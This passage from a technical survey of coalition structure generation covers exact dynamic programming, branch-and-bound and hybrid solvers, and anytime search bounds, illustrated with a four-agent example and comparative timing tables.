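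With four agents, a coalition of three has only one outsider, and any split of it leaves a part with two agents. IDP therefore skips all 12 of these splits and evaluates 13 instead of 25. It leaves the value of {2,3,4} at 115 and that of {1,3,4} at 100, so only one of the three routes to 150 remains, the one through {1,2}, {3,4}. For any number of agents, IDP never splits a coalition with more than two thirds of them, except the grand coalition.

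The proportion of splits that IDP skips approaches two thirds as the number of agents grows. Choosing a coalition and a way to split it divides the agents into three groups: the two parts and the outsiders. IDP evaluates a split only if the outsiders are the largest group or tied for largest, and by symmetry each group is the largest about a third of the time. Ties raise the proportion evaluated, which is 38.7% with 25 agents. A theorem by Michalak and colleagues puts the limit of this proportion at one third. They describe it as converging at around 37%, based on counts for up to 40 agents, but ties become rare so slowly that the proportion is still above its limit at that size.

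### The minimum number of splits

Michalak and colleagues also give a version, ODP, that evaluates as few splits as possible. It selects splits by the agents' numbers rather than the coalitions' sizes. When a structure's coalitions are listed in order of their lowest-numbered member, ODP reaches the structure only by splitting the union of the first two. For example, it reaches {1}, {2}, {3,4} only by splitting {1,2} into {1} and {2}. Every structure except the grand coalition is therefore reachable by exactly one path.

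ODP evaluates all 2^(n−1) − 1 splits of the grand coalition, plus one split for each structure with three coalitions. Structures with more coalitions need no additional splits, because the same split of a coalition works however the agents outside it are arranged. The total is (3^(n−1) − 1)/2, about a third as many as the original algorithm evaluates.

No smaller set of splits is sufficient. An algorithm can reach a structure with two coalitions only by splitting the grand coalition into those two. It can reach a structure with three coalitions X, Y and Z only by splitting X ∪ Y, X ∪ Z or Y ∪ Z into those parts, and none of these three splits leads to any other structure with two or three coalitions. It must therefore evaluate at least one separate split for each structure with two or three coalitions. With four agents, the minimum is 7 + 6 = 13 splits, which IDP also achieves. With ten agents,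 ODP evaluates 9,841 splits, IDP 11,416 and the original algorithm 28,501.

This is a minimum for methods that choose their splits in advance and must work for any values. A solver that uses the values as it runs can rule out more splits.

IDP and ODP guarantee only the best division of all the agents, while the original algorithm finds the best division of every group of agents. If agent 1 drops out, for example, the original algorithm's table already contains the value of the best division of the other three, 120. IDP's entry for that group is 115 because IDP never tried splitting the group.

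### Choosing coalition sizes and dividing the work

Another algorithm, EDP, keeps a path by splitting only the grand coalition and coalitions with an even number of agents. This works because any three coalitions include two whose sizes are both even or both odd, and merging those two gives a coalition of even size. With ten agents, EDP leaves 14,251 splits, half the original number, so it saves less than IDP.

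*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two processes that run at the same time. For ten agents, one process splits all coalitions of sizes 2, 4, 6 and 10, and the other splits those of sizes 2, 8 and 10. The first covers all but three of the 42 possible patterns of coalition sizes. The second covers those three (1, 2, 7; 2, 3, 5; and 1, 1, 1, 7), so the better of the two results is optimal.

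The first process evaluates 8,536 splits and the second 6,271. Each count is lower than ODP's, so running the two in parallel takes less time than ODP, although together they do about 50% more work. The lower counts do not contradict the proof that ODP evaluates the minimum number of splits, because neither process reaches every coalition structure by itself.

A program can choose the sizes once for each number of agents, because the coalition values do not affect whether those sizes cover every size pattern. In 2026, Taguelmimt and colleagues extended the approach so that such a calculation sets the number of processes, and argued that the size rules in IDP and EDP were hand-tuned and often not the fastest.

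### Fewer operations are not always faster

In *Optimizing Performance for Coalition Structure Generation Problems' IDP Algorithm*, Cruz-Mencía, Cerquides and colleagues tested how much of IDP's saving remains on a real computer. With fewer than 22 agents, the original algorithm was slightly faster than IDP, although IDP evaluated far fewer splits. The table of values still fitted in the processor's cache, so lookups were quick, and IDP's extra checks slowed it down. With larger tables, fetching values from main memory took most of the time, and IDP was 40–50% better.

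How a program generated the splits affected its running time more than how many it skipped. One standard method lists the parts in order of size, so IDP can go straight to the sizes it needs. Another uses an order that takes only seven machine instructions per split, but it generates many splits that IDP discards. The second method was still 7 to 11 times faster.

Michalak and colleagues found a similar gap with 26 agents. The original algorithm took 6,127 seconds, a size-based version took 3,776 and ODP took 2,206, even though the size-based version evaluates only slightly more splits than ODP.

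The algorithm can also use less memory. The original version keeps three tables, for the coalition values, f and the best splits. Rahwan and Jennings drop the table of best splits and compute the few needed splits at the end. If the original values aren't needed afterwards, the program can also overwrite them with f. For 30 agents, at 8 bytes per entry, these two changes reduce the memory from 26 gigabytes to 8.6. One table has to remain, so a machine can handle only one or two more agents than before.

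### Inclusion–exclusion

ODP's minimum applies to algorithms that compare splits one at a time. Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto (2009), in *Set Partitioning via Inclusion–Exclusion*, avoid these comparisons and reduce the 3^n factor in the running time to 2^n. They first count coalition structures, then encode the coalition values in the counts.

Suppose we want to count the ways to divide four agents into two pairs. There are six pairs, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to choose a first and a second pair if they may overlap. Some choices leave out an agent. Three pairs avoid agent 1, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 choices without agent 1, and the same holds for each of the other agents. Subtracting 4 × 9 = 36 removes too much, because a choice that leaves out two agents has been subtracted twice. There are six of these choices, one for each pair of missing agents, and adding them back gives

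36 − 36 + 6 = 6.

Two pairs contain at most four agents, so if they include all four, they cannot overlap. The six choices are the three structures with pattern 2, 2, each counted in both orders.

When coalitions can be of any size, the method must also track their total size, but it otherwise works the same way. For each group of agents, it uses a count of the permitted coalitions that lie inside that group. Computing each count separately takes about 3^n additions in total. The fast zeta transform instead goes through the agents one at a time. For each group that contains the current agent, it adds the count for the same group without that agent. The counts are complete once it has gone through all n agents. For 20 agents, this takes about 10 million additions instead of 3.5 billion.

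The method depends on subtraction, so it cannot find the best structure simply by replacing sums with maxima. We can subtract unwanted terms from a sum, but if the maximum is an unwanted candidate, we cannot recover the runner-up from it. *P-matchings Parameterized by Treewidth* (2023) makes the same point and describes the usual remedy of encoding the values in large integers.

To do this, each coalition counts as β^v(C) instead of 1, where β is a large whole number. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so a structure contributes β raised to its total value. For the division into pairs, the result is

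4·β^130 + 2·β^135,

since two structures are worth 130, one is worth 135, and each appears in both orders. If β is larger than any of the counts, these are the digits of a number written in base β, and the position of the leading digit is the best value, 135. With β = 17, the number has 167 decimal digits. Covering all size patterns at once takes a larger β, 257 for four agents, and the optimum of 150 then appears in a number with more than 360 digits.

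This gives the value of the best coalition structure but not the structure itself. To find the structure, the algorithm tentatively assigns one agent at a time to a coalition and checks whether the best value stays the same.

### What the 2^n leaves out

The algorithm of Björklund and colleagues requires integer values. If the largest value is M, they give a running time of 2^n · k² · M for divisions into at most k coalitions, leaving out smaller factors. For coalition structure generation, k can be as large as n. Because the time is proportional to M, each additional decimal digit in the values makes the algorithm about ten times slower. Yeh's recurrence handles ordinary decimal values without this slowdown.

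Rounding coalition values keeps M small but gives up exactness. Suppose there are 20 agents with non-negative coalition values, and we round each value down to a multiple of 1/2,000 of the largest, so that M = 2,000. A structure has at most 20 coalitions, so rounding lowers its total value by less than 1% of the largest value. The optimum is worth at least the largest value, so the structure found is within 1% of optimal.

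*Approximate Min-Sum Subset Convolution* (2024) offers better trade-offs for the corresponding step in cost-minimization problems, finding the cheapest two-way split of every group at once. To get within a factor of 1 + ε, one algorithm takes time proportional to 2^n · log M/ε. Another takes time proportional to 2^(3n/2)/√ε, regardless of M. Since 2^(3/2) is about 2.83, the second is only about six times faster than 3^n time for 30 agents, ignoring smaller factors.

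Björklund and colleagues also show how to avoid storing a table. If a program can compute any coalition's value quickly when needed, memory grows only polynomially with the number of agents, but running time rises to 3^n · k² · M.

In practice the method is very slow. Rahwan and colleagues report that its running time grows like 6^n. The figure comes from an experiment by Michalak and colleagues, who restricted the values to whole numbers from 0 to 9, ran the algorithm with up to 11 agents and extrapolated. They estimated that it would take more than five months for 15 agents, while ODP took 0.01 seconds.

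Michalak and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the theory treating arithmetic on huge numbers as a single step, but Björklund and colleagues assume that operations take one step only for numbers of constant size. Their bound includes the extra time for longer numbers, but writing it as O(2^n) omits both M and the polynomial factors.

Polynomial factors such as n^8 can look exponential over a short range. Between 5 and 11 agents, n^8 grows about 550-fold and 3^n about 730-fold, so it is hard to tell 2^n · n^8 from 6^n in small experiments. If the true growth were 2^n · n^8, the estimate for 15 agents would fall from over five months to about four weeks, still far longer than 0.01 seconds. With values up to 9, inclusion–exclusion would take 9 · n^8 · 2^n steps and become faster than ODP at about 100 agents, when the table of coalition values would have about 10^30 entries.

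## Exact solution by bounding and pruning

Dynamic programming does the same amount of work whatever the coalition values are, but a solver that uses the values as it runs can often rule out large groups of coalition structures without checking each one. The usual technique, branch and bound, builds a structure one coalition at a time and computes an upper limit on the value of any completion. If that limit is no higher than the best value found so far, the solver abandons the partial structure, or branch.

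### The integer program

General-purpose optimization software already uses branch and bound, so the simplest approach is to give it the whole problem as an integer program. Each coalition C gets a variable x_C, which is 1 if C belongs to the structure and 0 if it does not. The task is to

maximize Σ v(C) · x_C over all coalitions C,

subject to one constraint per agent: the variables of the coalitions that contain the agent must add up to 1.

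The software gets its upper bounds from the linear relaxation, in which each variable can take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation is much easier to solve, but its answer may not be a coalition structure. Suppose there are three agents, each pair is worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. The relaxation sets the variable for each pair to 0.5, for a total of 1.5, while the best structure is worth 1. The software then branches by solving the relaxation once with one of the fractional variables fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1.

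In the four-agent example, the relaxation gives exactly 150, so no branching is necessary. One can check this limit by hand. Assign the agents prices of 30, 40, 30 and 50. No coalition is worth more than the total price of its members, so no structure can be worth more than 30 + 40 + 30 + 50 = 150. (These prices are also a division of rewards in the core, since no group could earn more by leaving.)

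The difficulty is the size of the program. With 18 agents it has 262,143 variables, and the constraints contain 2.4 million entries, one for each agent in each coalition. With 25 agents there are 34 million variables and 419 million entries. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2009) left the commercial solver CPLEX out of its experiments because it had run out of memory above 18 agents in an earlier test. Computers have more memory now, but the program more than doubles in size with each added agent, so 64 times the memory allows at most six more agents.

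### Limits for each size pattern

Rahwan and colleagues instead use IP, an algorithm they first published in 2007. The name stands for integer partition, the mathematical term for a size pattern, not integer programming. IP computes limits for all the structures with the same size pattern at once. For 24 agents, there are only 1,575 patterns, compared with 17 million coalitions and 4.4 × 10^17 structures.

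IP computes an upper bound for a pattern by adding up the largest coalition value at each size, counting each size as often as it occurs in the pattern. It computes a lower bound by adding up the average values in the same way. By symmetry, every coalition of a given size appears in equally many structures with that pattern, so this sum equals the average value of those structures, and the best of them must be worth at least the average.

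In the four-agent example, the largest values for sizes 1 to 4 are 45, 80, 120 and 140, and the averages are 35, 65.83, 106.25 and 140.

| Size pattern | Structures | Lower limit (average) | Best structure | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 35 + 106.25 = 141.25 | 145 | 45 + 120 = 165 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 2 × 65.83 = 131.67 | 135 | 2 × 80 = 160 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 6 | 2 × 35 + 65.83 = 135.83 | 150 | 2 × 45 + 80 = 170 |
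| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 × 35 = 140 | 140 | 4 × 45 = 180 |

IP discards a pattern if its upper bound is below another pattern's lower bound. Here, structures with pattern 1, 3 are worth 141.25 on average, so the grand coalition, which is worth 140, cannot be optimal.

The upper bounds are too high because they allow coalitions to overlap. The bound of 165 for coalition sizes 1 and 3 combines {4} with {1,2,4}, which both contain agent 4. The bound for four singletons counts agent 4's value four times, although the only such structure is worth 140.

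IP evaluates some structures while reading the values. The grand coalition is one structure, and the singletons together form another. IP also reads the coalitions of size s in one order and those of size n − s in the reverse order, so each coalition comes up together with its complement and every structure with two coalitions is checked with almost no extra computation. After reading the 15 values in the example, IP has found a structure worth 145, and only the six structures with pattern 1, 1, 2 remain to be checked.

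### Searching the remaining patterns

IP first searches the remaining pattern with the highest upper limit. If that limit is above the optimum, IP would have to search the pattern anyway to prove that it contains nothing better. Once IP has found an optimal structure, it discards the patterns whose upper limits are below the optimum.

Within a pattern, IP chooses one coalition at a time, in order of size, using only the agents that are still free. A naive program would instead try every combination of coalitions with the right sizes and reject those that overlap. With 28 agents and coalitions of sizes 1 to 7, only about one combination in 13 billion is valid. If two coalitions have the same size, the one with the lowest-numbered agent comes first, so IP never generates the same structure twice.

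After each choice, IP adds the values of the chosen coalitions to the largest possible values for the remaining sizes. The search of pattern 1, 1, 2 starts with 145 as the value to beat:

| Singletons chosen | Limit for the branch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} | 30 + 40 + 80 = 150 | {3,4} completes it: 150, the new best |
| {1}, {3} | 30 + 25 + 80 = 135 | abandoned |
| {1}, {4} | 30 + 45 + 80 = 155 | {2,3} completes it: 130 |
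| {2}, {3} | 40 + 25 + 80 = 145 | abandoned |
| {2}, {4} | 40 + 45 + 80 = 165 | {1,3} completes it: 145 |
| {3} | 25 + 45 + 80 = 150 | abandoned before choosing a second singleton |

IP evaluates three of the six structures and proves that 150 is optimal. It had the answer after the first one.

### Why the running time depends on the values

In the worst case, IP checks every structure. Michalak and colleagues give an example in which the coalitions {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} and so on, up to the grand coalition, are each worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Every valuable coalition contains agent 1, so a structure can include only one of them, and the optimum is 1. But one coalition of each size is worth 1, so the upper limit for a pattern with k coalitions is k, and IP cannot discard any pattern with two or more coalitions. Within a pattern, it can abandon a branch only when one coalition is left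 to choose, and the remaining agents already determine that coalition.

The grand coalition is optimal here, and IP evaluates it at the start, then spends the rest of its run proving that no other solution is better. The linear relaxation would prove this immediately, with a dual value of 1 for agent 1 and 0 for every other agent. Rahwan and colleagues suggest using linear programming to improve IP's bounds in future work.

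IP's published worst case is O(n^n), a loose upper bound on the number of coalition structures. For 20 agents, n^n is about two trillion times the actual number. Checking every structure still takes far longer than dynamic programming.

On randomly generated values, IP usually does far better. How much better depends on the value distribution, the random rule that generates the values. Rahwan and colleagues tested three:

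- Uniform: a coalition's value is its size times a random number between 0 and 1.
- Normal: a coalition's value is its size times a normally distributed number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.
- NDCS (normally distributed coalition structures): a coalition's value is normally distributed, with both mean and variance equal to its size.

A rough calculation for 20 agents shows why Normal is easy and NDCS is hard. There are 92,378 ways to divide the agents into two coalitions of ten, and about 655 million ways to divide them into ten pairs.

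Under Normal, the upper limit for two coalitions of ten is typically about 29, and the best such structure is worth about 26.2. The upper limit for ten pairs is about 25.5, so IP can discard all 655 million structures of that kind without examining them. Large coalitions have an advantage under this rule because multiplying by size also multiplies the random variation. There are also few structures to search when each has few coalitions.

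Under NDCS, the upper limit is about 49 for two coalitions of ten and 59 for ten pairs. The optimum averages at most about 56, so IP usually has to search the structures made of ten pairs. Every structure's value has the same distribution, with mean 20 and variance 20, but the upper limits still rise with the number of coalitions because IP adds up more maxima that are unlikely to occur together in one structure. The patterns with the highest limits are therefore also the ones with the most structures.

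The uniform distribution is the easiest of the three. The best structure is worth almost as much as the highest upper bound, so IP can often stop soon after reading the coalition values.

Rahwan and colleagues designed NDCS to remove the advantage that the other two rules give to structures with few coalitions. Structures share coalitions, so their values are correlated. Rahwan and colleagues' description of the values as independent is therefore not quite right, nor is Michalak and colleagues' conclusion that all structures are equally likely to be optimal. But NDCS is still a harder test than the other two rules. Comparing papers also requires checking how each one defines its distributions. Michalak and colleagues, for example, define Normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 for coalitions of every size, which favours structures with many coalitions.

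In every test that Rahwan and colleagues ran with 15 to 27 agents, IP was faster than IDP, the dynamic programming algorithm that skips about two thirds of the splits. Its advantage ranged from a factor of 1.7, for 16 agents under NDCS, to a factor of 570, for 27 agents under Uniform. The larger figure uses an extrapolated time for IDP, which they measured only up to 25 agents.

### Combining the search with dynamic programming

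IP is usually fast but very slow in the worst case, while dynamic programming always takes about 3^n steps. Running both at once and stopping when either finishes would give the better of the two times. The hybrid algorithms also let each method use the other's results.

An early hybrid, IDP-IP, ran dynamic programming up to a chosen coalition size and then switched to IP. Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings (2012), in *A Hybrid Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation*, found that running dynamic programming first could make IP much slower. With 20 agents, dynamic programming took only 0.05 seconds to find the best division of every coalition of up to six agents, but under NDCS and two other distributions, IP then took significantly longer than it would have without this information.

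The cause was higher upper limits. IDP-IP replaced each coalition's value v(C) with f(C), the value of its best division, so that searching one pattern also covered the patterns reachable from it by further splits. But f(C) is never smaller than v(C), so the limits went up and IP could abandon fewer branches. In the four-agent example, the largest value for a pair rises from 80 to 85, because agents 2 and 4 are worth a total of 85 when separated, and the limit for pattern 2, 2 rises from 160 to 170.

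Their replacement ran the two methods at the same time, and Michalak and colleagues developed it into ODP-IP. ODP-IP uses the table of best divisions in three ways while dynamic programming is still filling it in.

IP skips any pattern that dynamic programming has already covered, so the faster method on a given instance does more of the search. No one has to choose when to switch between them.

Second, IP can abandon a branch, even one with a high upper limit, if the members of its coalitions would be worth more grouped differently. In the search above, IP had to complete the branch {1}, {4} because its limit was 155. The table shows that agents 1 and 4 are worth 80 together and 75 apart, so no optimal structure can contain both singletons.

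This test becomes more powerful as a branch grows. Nine agents can form 21,147 coalition structures. In a problem with 19 agents, dynamic programming finds the best structure for every group of nine in less than 0.2 seconds. The search can then discard any branch whose first nine agents are not divided in the best possible way.

Third, IP can search several patterns together. With ten agents, five patterns, including 2, 4, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 4, contain a pair and a coalition of four and differ only in how they divide the remaining four agents. IP chooses the pair and the coalition of four once for all five patterns, then looks up the best division of the other four agents in the table.

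ODP-IP stops when either half has finished, so it takes at most O(3^n) steps. Michalak and colleagues tested it on ten distributions with 15 to 25 agents. On every distribution it was faster than both IP and ODP, the dynamic programming algorithm with the fewest splits, and sometimes 10 to 100 times faster. ODP-IP uses two processors where the others use one, but that alone could at most double its speed.

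Two later hybrids, ODSS (2020) and BOSS (2021), also combine IDP with IP. BOSS searches in two directions and is designed to reduce the overlap between them.

### Choosing coalition sizes in advance

In the worst case, these hybrids are only as fast as their dynamic programming half. Taguelmimt and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with SMART, which runs three methods in parallel:

- CDP is the two-process dynamic programming method from the previous section, with coalition sizes chosen by an offline calculation.
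- GRAD runs further dynamic programming processes that each aim to cover only a certain share of the patterns, from 10% to 100%, as quickly as possible. For ten agents and a target of 90%, the best choice is to split the same sizes as CDP's first process, which leaves only three patterns uncovered. If IP-style limits rule out those three, the search is over.
- DIPS is a parallel version of IP's search. When a CDP or GRAD process finishes, DIPS takes over its processor and uses it to search another pattern.

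The offline calculation runs only once for each number of agents, but comparing all pairs of size sets takes time that grows at least as fast as 4^n, which is faster than the time to solve an instance by dynamic programming grows. With 27 agents there are 34 million size sets and about 560 trillion pairs, many of which the program can skip.

Taguelmimt and colleagues first presented SEFAR at a conference in 2022, before SMART, and later updated the paper. SEFAR's offline calculation also sets the number of processes. For each size pattern, a preprocessing program finds the set of coalition sizes that reaches the pattern fastest. The program starts with the patterns that have the most coalitions, since a set that reaches one of these usually reaches many others on the way, and then removes redundant sets.

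For eight agents, this leaves three processes. One splits coalitions of sizes 2, 7 and 8, another splits sizes 5 and 8, and the last splits sizes 2, 4 and 8. They evaluate 659, 967 and 645 splits respectively, while ODP evaluates 1,093, so SEFAR finishes slightly sooner but does about twice as much work in total. Each process also uses the upper limits to discard patterns during the search, so SEFAR can stop before all the processes have finished.

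The SMART and SEFAR papers report worst-case times on the same type of processor, and their figures for IDP and ODP are identical for 20 to 22 agents. The table below combines their times, in seconds. P-IDP is a version of IDP that uses two processes.

| Agents | IDP (1 process) | ODP (1 process) | P-IDP (2 processes) | CDP, part of SMART (2 processes) | SEFAR (several processes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
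| 20 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 21 | 15.9 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 22 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 15.7 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 887 | 675 | 593 | 427 | – |
| 27 | 7,078 | 5,508 | 5,196 | 3,390 | – |

CDP takes about half as long as IDP but only 7% to 35% less time than P-IDP, so much of its gain over IDP comes from using a second process. Much of SMART's advantage also comes from using more processes. With 24 agents on the Normal distribution, SMART took about 91% less time than ODP-IP and 92% less than BOSS. But when Taguelmimt and colleagues built a version of ODP-IP that uses as many processes as SMART, SMART took only 54% less time, which reduces its advantage over ODP-IP from elevenfold to about twofold. SMART was still the fastest on every distribution they tried, with 20 to 27 agents.

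The evidence for SEFAR is thinner because its tests cover only 15 to 22 agents, a range in which even plain IDP finishes within 25 seconds. SEFAR's worst-case time for 22 agents was 7.9 seconds, about a third of IDP's, but SEFAR again used more processes. When it also used upper limits, SEFAR beat ODP-IP and BOSS on some distributions and roughly matched them on others. ODP-IP won on Modified Normal, in which a fifth of the coalitions receive a random bonus.

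Taguelmimt and colleagues did not time SEFAR against SMART. The table suggests that SEFAR's dynamic programming is faster than CDP, but CDP is only one part of SMART, and the other parts matter most on easy instances.

### How many agents exact solvers can handle

The published tests of these solvers end at 27 agents. Dynamic programming should take about three times as long with each added agent. CDP's measured times grew by an average factor of 2.96 per agent between 20 and 27 agents, although the factor for individual steps varied from less than 2 to more than 4. The following times for 30 or more agents are extrapolated at a factor of 3 per agent.

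| Agents | CDP, from 3,390 s at 27 agents | SEFAR, from 7.9 s at 22 agents | Memory for one table of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 hours | 14 hours | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 35 | 257 days | 146 days | 275 gigabytes |
| 40 | 171 years | 97 years | 8.8 terabytes |

The SEFAR column is less reliable because it starts from a smaller problem and assumes enough processors are available for every process.

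For arbitrary values, the practical limit is therefore a little above 30 agents. Faster hardware raises it only slightly, since a machine a thousand times faster would handle about six more agents in the same time. Memory becomes a problem at about the same point. The test machine's 256 gigabytes could not hold the values for 35 agents at 8 bytes each.

A claim that a solver handles 30 agents in seconds can still be true, because the extrapolation describes the worst case. Under the Uniform distribution, IP needed 0.175% of IDP's estimated time for 27 agents. That is about 12 seconds if IDP takes the 7,078 seconds in the table above. If the time then only doubled with each added agent, as the number of values does, 30 agents would take about 100 seconds, and several processors could reduce this further. This would depend on the value distribution and would not hold for values like those of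 NDCS.

All the distributions in these tests are artificial, so it is hard to say which case a real application resembles. Perhaps the closest to an application is Agent-based Uniform, in which each agent has an average ability and performs randomly above or below it in each coalition. Problems based on real values, such as freight savings or the scores of software teams, could be easier or harder to prune.

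The timings also exclude the time needed to compute the coalition values. At one second per value, this would take far longer than the extrapolated 25 hours for 30 agents.

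## What a partial search can guarantee

When there are too many agents for an exact solver, one can examine only some of the coalition structures and keep the best. That structure may be good, but an unexamined one could be far better. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) identified the smallest search that limits how much better it could be. With n agents, the best structure found in that search is worth at least 1/n of the optimum, which corresponds to a bound of β = n.

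### The smallest search that proves a bound

The search examines the grand coalition and all 2^(n−1) − 1 divisions of the agents into two coalitions, which makes 2^(n−1) structures in all. Every coalition except the grand coalition appears in exactly one of these divisions, paired with the coalition of all the other agents, so at least one examined structure contains the most valuable coalition. By the earlier argument for non-negative values, such a structure is worth at least 1/n of the optimum, because the optimum has at most n coalitions. This assumes that a coalition is worth the same in every structure.

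The argument fails if coalitions can have negative values. Suppose there are three agents, where agent 1 is worth 10 alone, the pair {2,3} is worth −10, and every other coalition is worth 0. All four structures in the search are worth 0, but the three singletons together are worth 10, so no finite β holds. Sandholm and colleagues remark that only the coalitions covered by the search need non-negative values. That does not relax the condition here, because a search must cover every coalition to prove any bound.

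The bound is tight, meaning that this search cannot guarantee anything better. If each agent is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth 0, the best structure found has one agent alone and is worth 1. The optimum, with all agents alone, is worth n. (This needs at least three agents, since with two the search covers everything.)

No other set of 2^(n−1) or fewer structures gives any bound. By the adversary argument, a search must see every coalition to give a bound, so it must include the grand coalition, which is a structure by itself. Suppose the search leaves out r of the two-way divisions, each of which has one side that contains agent 1. No structure can contain two of these sides, so seeing them all takes r other structures. Each of those structures breaks the corresponding side without agent 1 into smaller coalitions. These pieces are all too small to be the largest of the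 sides without agent 1, so seeing that side takes at least one more structure. A search that leaves out r two-way divisions must therefore add at least r + 1 other structures, which brings its total above 2^(n−1).

The result is encouraging because the search covers only 0.44% of the structures for 10 agents, 0.0012% for 15 and 0.0000010% for 20, and this share approaches zero as the number of agents grows. The search also examines fewer structures than there are coalition values in the input.

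The search examines 537 million structures for 30 agents and 550 billion for 40, and with 40 agents it guarantees a structure worth at least 2.5% of the optimum. For arbitrary coalition values, no method that picks the best of the structures it has examined can prove a bound by examining fewer. Polynomial-time guarantees require assumptions about how the values arise.

Sandholm and colleagues used the theorem to show that the earlier algorithms they knew of for arbitrary values guaranteed no bound on how far their results could be from the optimum, because they examined too few structures. One of these, by Shehory and Kraus, considers only coalitions up to a chosen size. Rahwan and colleagues point out that its guarantee is only relative to the best structure made of coalitions within that limit. If a larger coalition is worth a thousand times more, the result is poor even though the guarantee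 holds.

### One more structure halves the bound

The worst case above depends on many valuable singletons, so the search can rule it out by examining the structure in which every agent is alone. The singletons in the optimum then count as one group, as in the earlier case where mergers between outsiders never benefit a coalition. Every other coalition has at least two agents, so β falls from n to n/2, rounded up.

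In the four-agent example, the smallest search examines eight structures. The best two, {{1}, {2,3,4}} and {{3}, {1,2,4}}, are each worth 145. With β = 4, the optimum could be as high as 580. Also examining the four singletons, which are worth 140 together, doesn't improve the best value found, but it lowers β to 2 and the limit to 290. The actual ratio of the optimum to the best value found is about 1.03 in both cases.

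The guaranteed quality has risen from 25% to 50% of the optimum, while the actual quality has stayed at 97%. β reflects what the solver has ruled out, so it can improve even if the answer doesn't change.

The solver also has good reason to be cautious. Suppose it sees only the total value of each structure, not the values of the coalitions. A different game produces exactly the same nine totals:

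| Coalitions | Value in the other game |
|---|---|
| {1}, {4}, {2,3} | 0 each |
| {2}, {3}, {1,3,4} | 70 each |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,3}, {2,4} | 65 each |
| {1,4}, {1,2,3} | 135 each |
| {1,2,4} | 75 |
| {2,3,4} | 145 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 140 |

Here {2}, {3}, {1,4} is worth 275, so an answer worth 145 is only 53% of the optimum. The solver cannot determine from the nine totals which of the two games it is solving.

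### Searching further

If time remains, Sandholm and colleagues' algorithm continues from the singletons towards larger coalitions, searching all structures with n − 1 coalitions, then those with n − 2, and so on. Each stage adds structures that contain new combinations of small coalitions, so the coalitions in the optimal structure can be split into fewer groups that each appear together in a structure already searched. After the stage with l coalitions, β is n/h rounded down, where h = ⌊(n − l)/2⌋ + 2, except that n/h is rounded up if n is one less than a multiple of h and n − l is even.

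The order of the search affects the guarantee. For 10 agents, adding the all-singletons structure to the smallest search guarantees β = 5 after 513 structures. Continuing instead from two coalitions to three takes 9,842 structures and still cannot guarantee better than β = 5. A search that starts with the singletons and only merges coalitions gives no bound until it finishes, because it reaches the grand coalition last.

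Dang and Jennings (2004) start with the same structures but then examine those that contain one very large coalition. Suppose the solver has examined every structure in which some coalition has at least half of the agents. Then any collection of coalitions that together contain at most half of the agents appears in one of these structures, with all the other agents in a single coalition.

If the solver has not examined an optimal structure, we can merge that structure's coalitions into groups for as long as two groups together contain at most half of the agents. Once no more merges are possible, at most three groups remain, because any two contain more than half of the agents and four would contain more than n. Each group is worth no more than the best structure found, so β = 3. Rahwan and colleagues give the general rule that examining every structure with a coalition of at least n(q − 1)/q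 agents gives β = 2q − 1.

The table shows how many structures each order needs for 24 agents, calculated from these rules.

| Target | Sandholm and colleagues | Dang and Jennings |
|---|---|---|
| β = 12 or better | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| β = 6 or better | 128 million | 3.4 billion |
| β = 5 or better | 96 billion | 3.4 billion |
| β = 4 or better | 1.7 trillion | 13 trillion |
| β = 3 or better | 1,580 trillion | 13 trillion |

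Neither order is always better. Rahwan and colleagues (2009) report that the Sandholm order requires searching more than 22 trillion structures for β = 4. Their figure includes an unnecessary stage because they used a simplified bound without the rounding.

A later algorithm by Rahwan and colleagues searches one size pattern at a time. It chooses patterns so that every remaining pattern splits into a few groups of sizes, each found in a pattern already searched. With four agents, for instance, the pattern {1, 1, 2} splits into {1, 1}, which is found in {1, 1, 1, 1}, and {2}, which is found in {2, 2}. For nine agents and β = 2, this method examines about 2,000 structures, compared with about 10,000 in the Sandholm order and about 21,000 in the Dang and Jennings order.

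The last figure makes Dang and Jennings' method look worse than it is. Their rule gives only odd bounds, so the only step left after β = 3 is a complete search, and 21,000 is practically all of the 21,147 structures that nine agents have. Their method reaches β = 3 after searching 2,393 structures, although the Sandholm order needs only 755.

All three methods examine more structures than necessary because they only compare totals and ignore that structures share coalitions. A solver can instead examine the all-singletons structure and every structure with exactly one coalition of two or more agents. There are 2^n − n of these, or 503 for nine agents. The difference in value between a one-coalition structure and the all-singletons structure is that coalition's gain. The value of any other structure is the all-singletons value plus the gains of its coalitions. In the four-agent example, the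 structure {1,2}, {3,4} must be worth 140 − 20 + 10 = 130.

The solver can work out the value of every structure after examining fewer than twice as many structures as the smallest search does, even if some values are negative. It can then find the optimum by dynamic programming, which takes at most 9,841 comparisons for nine agents. Sandholm and colleagues recommend dynamic programming when the solver has access to individual coalition values and has time to finish. Dynamic programming on the gains also works when the solver has only structure totals. Searching stage by stage is useful mainly when the solver lacks the memory for a table of gains or the time for about 3^n steps.

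### Bounds that use the coalition values

The bounds so far hold for every non-negative characteristic function. A solver can compute them before seeing any coalition values, but they have to allow for the worst possible game. Once it knows the values, it can often compute a much tighter upper bound on the optimum.

The table compares several limits for the four-agent example. The value found is 145 in every case, and the last three limits come from methods described in earlier sections.

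| Information used | Limit on the optimum | β |
|---|---|---|
| Eight structures, any non-negative values | 580 | 4 |
| Singletons as well, any non-negative values | 290 | 2 |
| The totals of these nine structures | 275 | 1.90 |
| Largest coalition value at each size | 170 | 1.17 |
| Each agent's largest equal share | 165 | 1.14 |
| Agent prices from the linear relaxation | 150 | 1.03 |

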